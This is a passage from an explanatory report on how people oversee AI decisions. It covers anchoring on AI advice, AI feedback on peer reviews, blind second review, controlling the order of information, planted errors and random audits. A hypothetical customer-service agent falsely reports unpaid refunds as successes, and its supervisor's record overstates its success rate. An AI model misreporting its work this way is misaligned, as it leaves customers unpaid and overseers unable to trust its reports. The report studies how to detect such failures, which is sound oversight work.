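The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same reluctance to change an answer when they reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

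An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people's confidence in their first answer affects whether they follow an AI that contradicts it. According to the paper, resisting advice helps only when the advice is wrong, so it is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

But people do not always stick to their first judgement. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024), 108 researchers reviewed a fake computer science paper. Some of them first saw a frozen version of an animated chart, which made the paper's main result look much weaker than it was. After these reviewers scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the working chart and let them revise their scores. The revised scores were not significantly different from those of reviewers who had seen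 the working chart from the start.

That trial did not involve AI, and its failure to find an effect does not prove that there is none. The reviewers could also easily justify changing their scores, because they had new evidence and the mistake was not their fault. The radiologists saw only the AI's verdicts and confidence levels, which gave them little reason to think that they had misread the X-ray. If the supervisor has marked the kettle refund as paid, an empty ledger entry may therefore change her mind more easily than a low score from an AI judge. Showing evidence without a verdict also helped fact-checkers in an earlier experiment, but no trial of this kind of review has compared showing evidence with showing a verdict after people have committed to an answer.

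### Feedback on a finished review

An AI can also comment on a reviewer's work after she has finished, without giving its own verdict on the case. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, tried this in its 2025 review cycle. After a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. The system sent its suggestions privately, and the reviewer could ignore them.

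One reviewer had written that a paper might not suit the conference, and the feedback suggested explaining which parts did not fit. The reviewer had also listed studies missing from the paper, and the feedback suggested specifying which aspects of those studies were relevant.

For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Forty of the 51 said they had intended to revise their reviews, and 29 said they had done so. Most of those who described their changes had added explanations, clarified their wording or given more specific suggestions. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes.

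Many reviewers found the feedback generic. Some agreed that it had improved their writing but did not find it useful, because their main job was to judge the research. One disliked receiving criticism after finishing the work. Chen, Zhong and colleagues also describe a randomised trial that ICLR's team ran on more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews, making them clearer and more informative, and authors and reviewers engaged more with one another.

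None of this shows that the reviews became more accurate. Suppose a reviewer wrongly believes that a paper lacks a necessary experiment. After reading the feedback, she might describe the experiment in detail and explain how to run it. Her review would be longer, clearer and easier to act on, but still wrong. She might sincerely report in a survey that the review had improved.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and had no independent ratings of the reviews, which were confidential. Their volunteers may also have been unusually engaged, since more than half said they had revised their reviews, compared with about a quarter in the ICLR trial. Researchers could test accuracy by giving reviewers papers with known flaws, randomly assigning some reviewers to receive the feedback, and counting how many flaws each group found and how many sound results each group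 rejected.

### A second person who decides alone

In a blind second review, another person judges the case without seeing the first person's answer or the AI's. Uber required two employees to agree before it deactivated a driver, but both started from the same fraud flag. A blind reviewer at the customer-service firm would start from the case records instead.

Berger and colleagues studied a version called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers calculated what this procedure would have decided by combining unaided judgements already in the ten datasets, rather than running a new trial. They then compared the results with the decisions people had made after seeing the AI's advice.

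The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with the first person.

| | First person sees the AI's answer and decides | Second person decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person therefore corrected under-reliance but let more of the AI's errors through. Across all cases, including those where the first person and the AI agreed, the tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary AI advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. If those differences stayed the same for a weaker AI, the advantage would disappear at an AI accuracy of about 53 per cent.

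The procedure needed a second person in a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the dataset. It worked best when the tiebreaker was highly accurate, so a firm could reserve its senior staff for disputed cases. It also depends on people being able to do the task. People alone were right only 51 per cent of the time at detecting fake hotel reviews, and on that task the procedure did worse than some versions of AI advice that included explanations.

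In the earlier refund example, the agent and the first staff member disagreed on 260 of the 1,000 decisions. If a second staff member settles these and is also right 90 per cent of the time, 26 of them will be wrong. The agent and the first staff member both got another 20 wrong, so the firm gets 954 decisions right, compared with 800 for the agent alone and 900 for one staff member alone.

However, the firm should not score the agent against these final decisions. The agent would match 830 of them, so its accuracy would appear to be 83 per cent instead of 80. The overstatement could be larger in practice, because people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. In Berger's data, the second person agreed with the AI in more than half of the disputes where the AI was wrong, without having seen its answer.

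### Controlling the order of information

Fingerprint examiners face a similar problem when a computer suggests possible matches. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches a database for prints that resemble a mark from a crime scene and ranks the results. The examiner decides whether any of them came from the same finger as the mark. The ranking may influence this decision, and a print that closely resembles the mark can still belong to the wrong person.

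The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and his colleagues ran an experiment in which they changed the order of a computer's search results before examiners saw them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that the examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared at the top of the list. The order no longer reflected the computer's assessment, so the extra time was not due to how well the print matched. A supervisor whose dashboard sorts cases by an AI judge's score might similarly examine the first few closely and skim the rest.

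Fingerprint services can reduce such influence by controlling when examiners see each piece of information. At a service described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, examiners finish analysing the crime-scene mark before they see a possible match. This matters most when the mark is blurred, because an examiner who has already seen a clear print may look for its features in the mark and think she has found them. The service also hides names and other details irrelevant to the comparison.

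Examiners there can still see the computer's similarity score. The service is considering hiding it and shuffling the candidates, but according to the paper, this needs more research. If the ranking is usually right, examiners may take longer to reach the best candidate in a shuffled list. Dror's experiment shows why the order matters, but it does not measure how many errors the new procedure would prevent or how much time it would take.

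In the kettle case, under controlled release, the supervisor would first see the customer's request and the payments ledger, and record whether the refund went through. She would then see the agent's summary and, last, the AI judge's score. She would still have all the information when she made her final decision, and the firm would have a record of how each item changed her mark.

### Planted errors with known answers

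These procedures change what the supervisor sees, but the firm still needs to know how many failures she catches. It can measure this by adding cases with known answers to her queue. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the firm randomly selects 50 confirmed failures from an earlier month and mixes them, with the agent's original reports, into the 1,000 new cases. The supervisor catches 20, so her estimated catch rate is 40 per cent. She has also marked 80 of the new cases, or 8 per cent, as failures. If she never rejects good work, the firm can estimate the true failure rate:

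True failure rate = recorded failure rate / catch rate = 0.08 / 0.40 = 20 per cent

The agent's success rate is therefore about 80 per cent, not the 92 per cent in her record. With only 50 planted cases, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 54 per cent, which would put the agent's success rate between 70 and 85 per cent.

The planted failures also have to resemble the real ones. In the earlier example, the supervisor caught every failure that the agent admitted but only a fifth of those it reported as successes. If the firm planted only admitted failures, she would catch all 50, and the estimated success rate would wrongly stay at 92 per cent. If it planted only false claims of success, she would catch about 10, and the estimate would fall to 60 per cent.

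Planting errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If an agent fails in only 10 of 1,000 cases, planting 50 more failures makes them nearly six times as common. The supervisor may then reject cases more readily and catch more failures during the test than she normally does. Planting fewer at a time would reduce this effect, but the firm would need longer to collect enough cases.

Skitka's flight simulator study and the experiments with wrong marks and wrong emissions figures all used deliberate errors to measure how well people check a machine. They did not test whether regularly planting errors makes reviewers more careful at work. In the example, the planted cases add 5 per cent to the number reviewed. The firm must also confirm the answers beforehand, remove the planted cases from its statistics and prevent them from triggering real refunds.

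### Random audits of accepted cases

A random audit uses real cases, so the firm does not have to build realistic test cases. Someone other than the supervisor draws a random sample of the cases the supervisor accepted and checks each against independent evidence, such as the payments ledger, without seeing the agent's summary. These are mostly cases where the agent claimed success and the supervisor agreed, which reviews of disagreements leave out.

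Suppose the auditor checks 200 randomly chosen accepted cases and finds that 20 are wrong. The estimated error rate among accepted cases is 20/200, or 10 per cent. An approximate 95 per cent interval is:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.10 ± 0.042

The interval runs from about 6 to 14 per cent. If the firm repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true error rate.

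The supervisor accepted 920 of the 1,000 cases, so the estimate implies that she wrongly accepted about 92 (plausible range 54 to 130). Adding the 80 failures she caught brings the total to about 172, which gives a success rate of about 83 per cent (range 79 to 87). That range includes the true rate of 80 per cent, but her recorded rate of 92 per cent is well above it.

Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases. At ten minutes each, checking 200 cases takes about 33 hours. The firm could audit fewer cases each month and combine the results, as long as neither the agent nor the review procedure changed over those months.

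The firm cannot get this estimate by checking only flagged cases, however many it checks. Suppose customers complained about 40 of the 920 accepted cases, and the auditor finds that 30 of those 40 are wrong. The error rate among the complaints is 75 per cent, whether the other 880 cases contain no errors or 300. A random sample of accepted cases is as likely to include the kettle case, which drew no complaint, as any other, so the auditor may check the ledger and find that the refund is missing.
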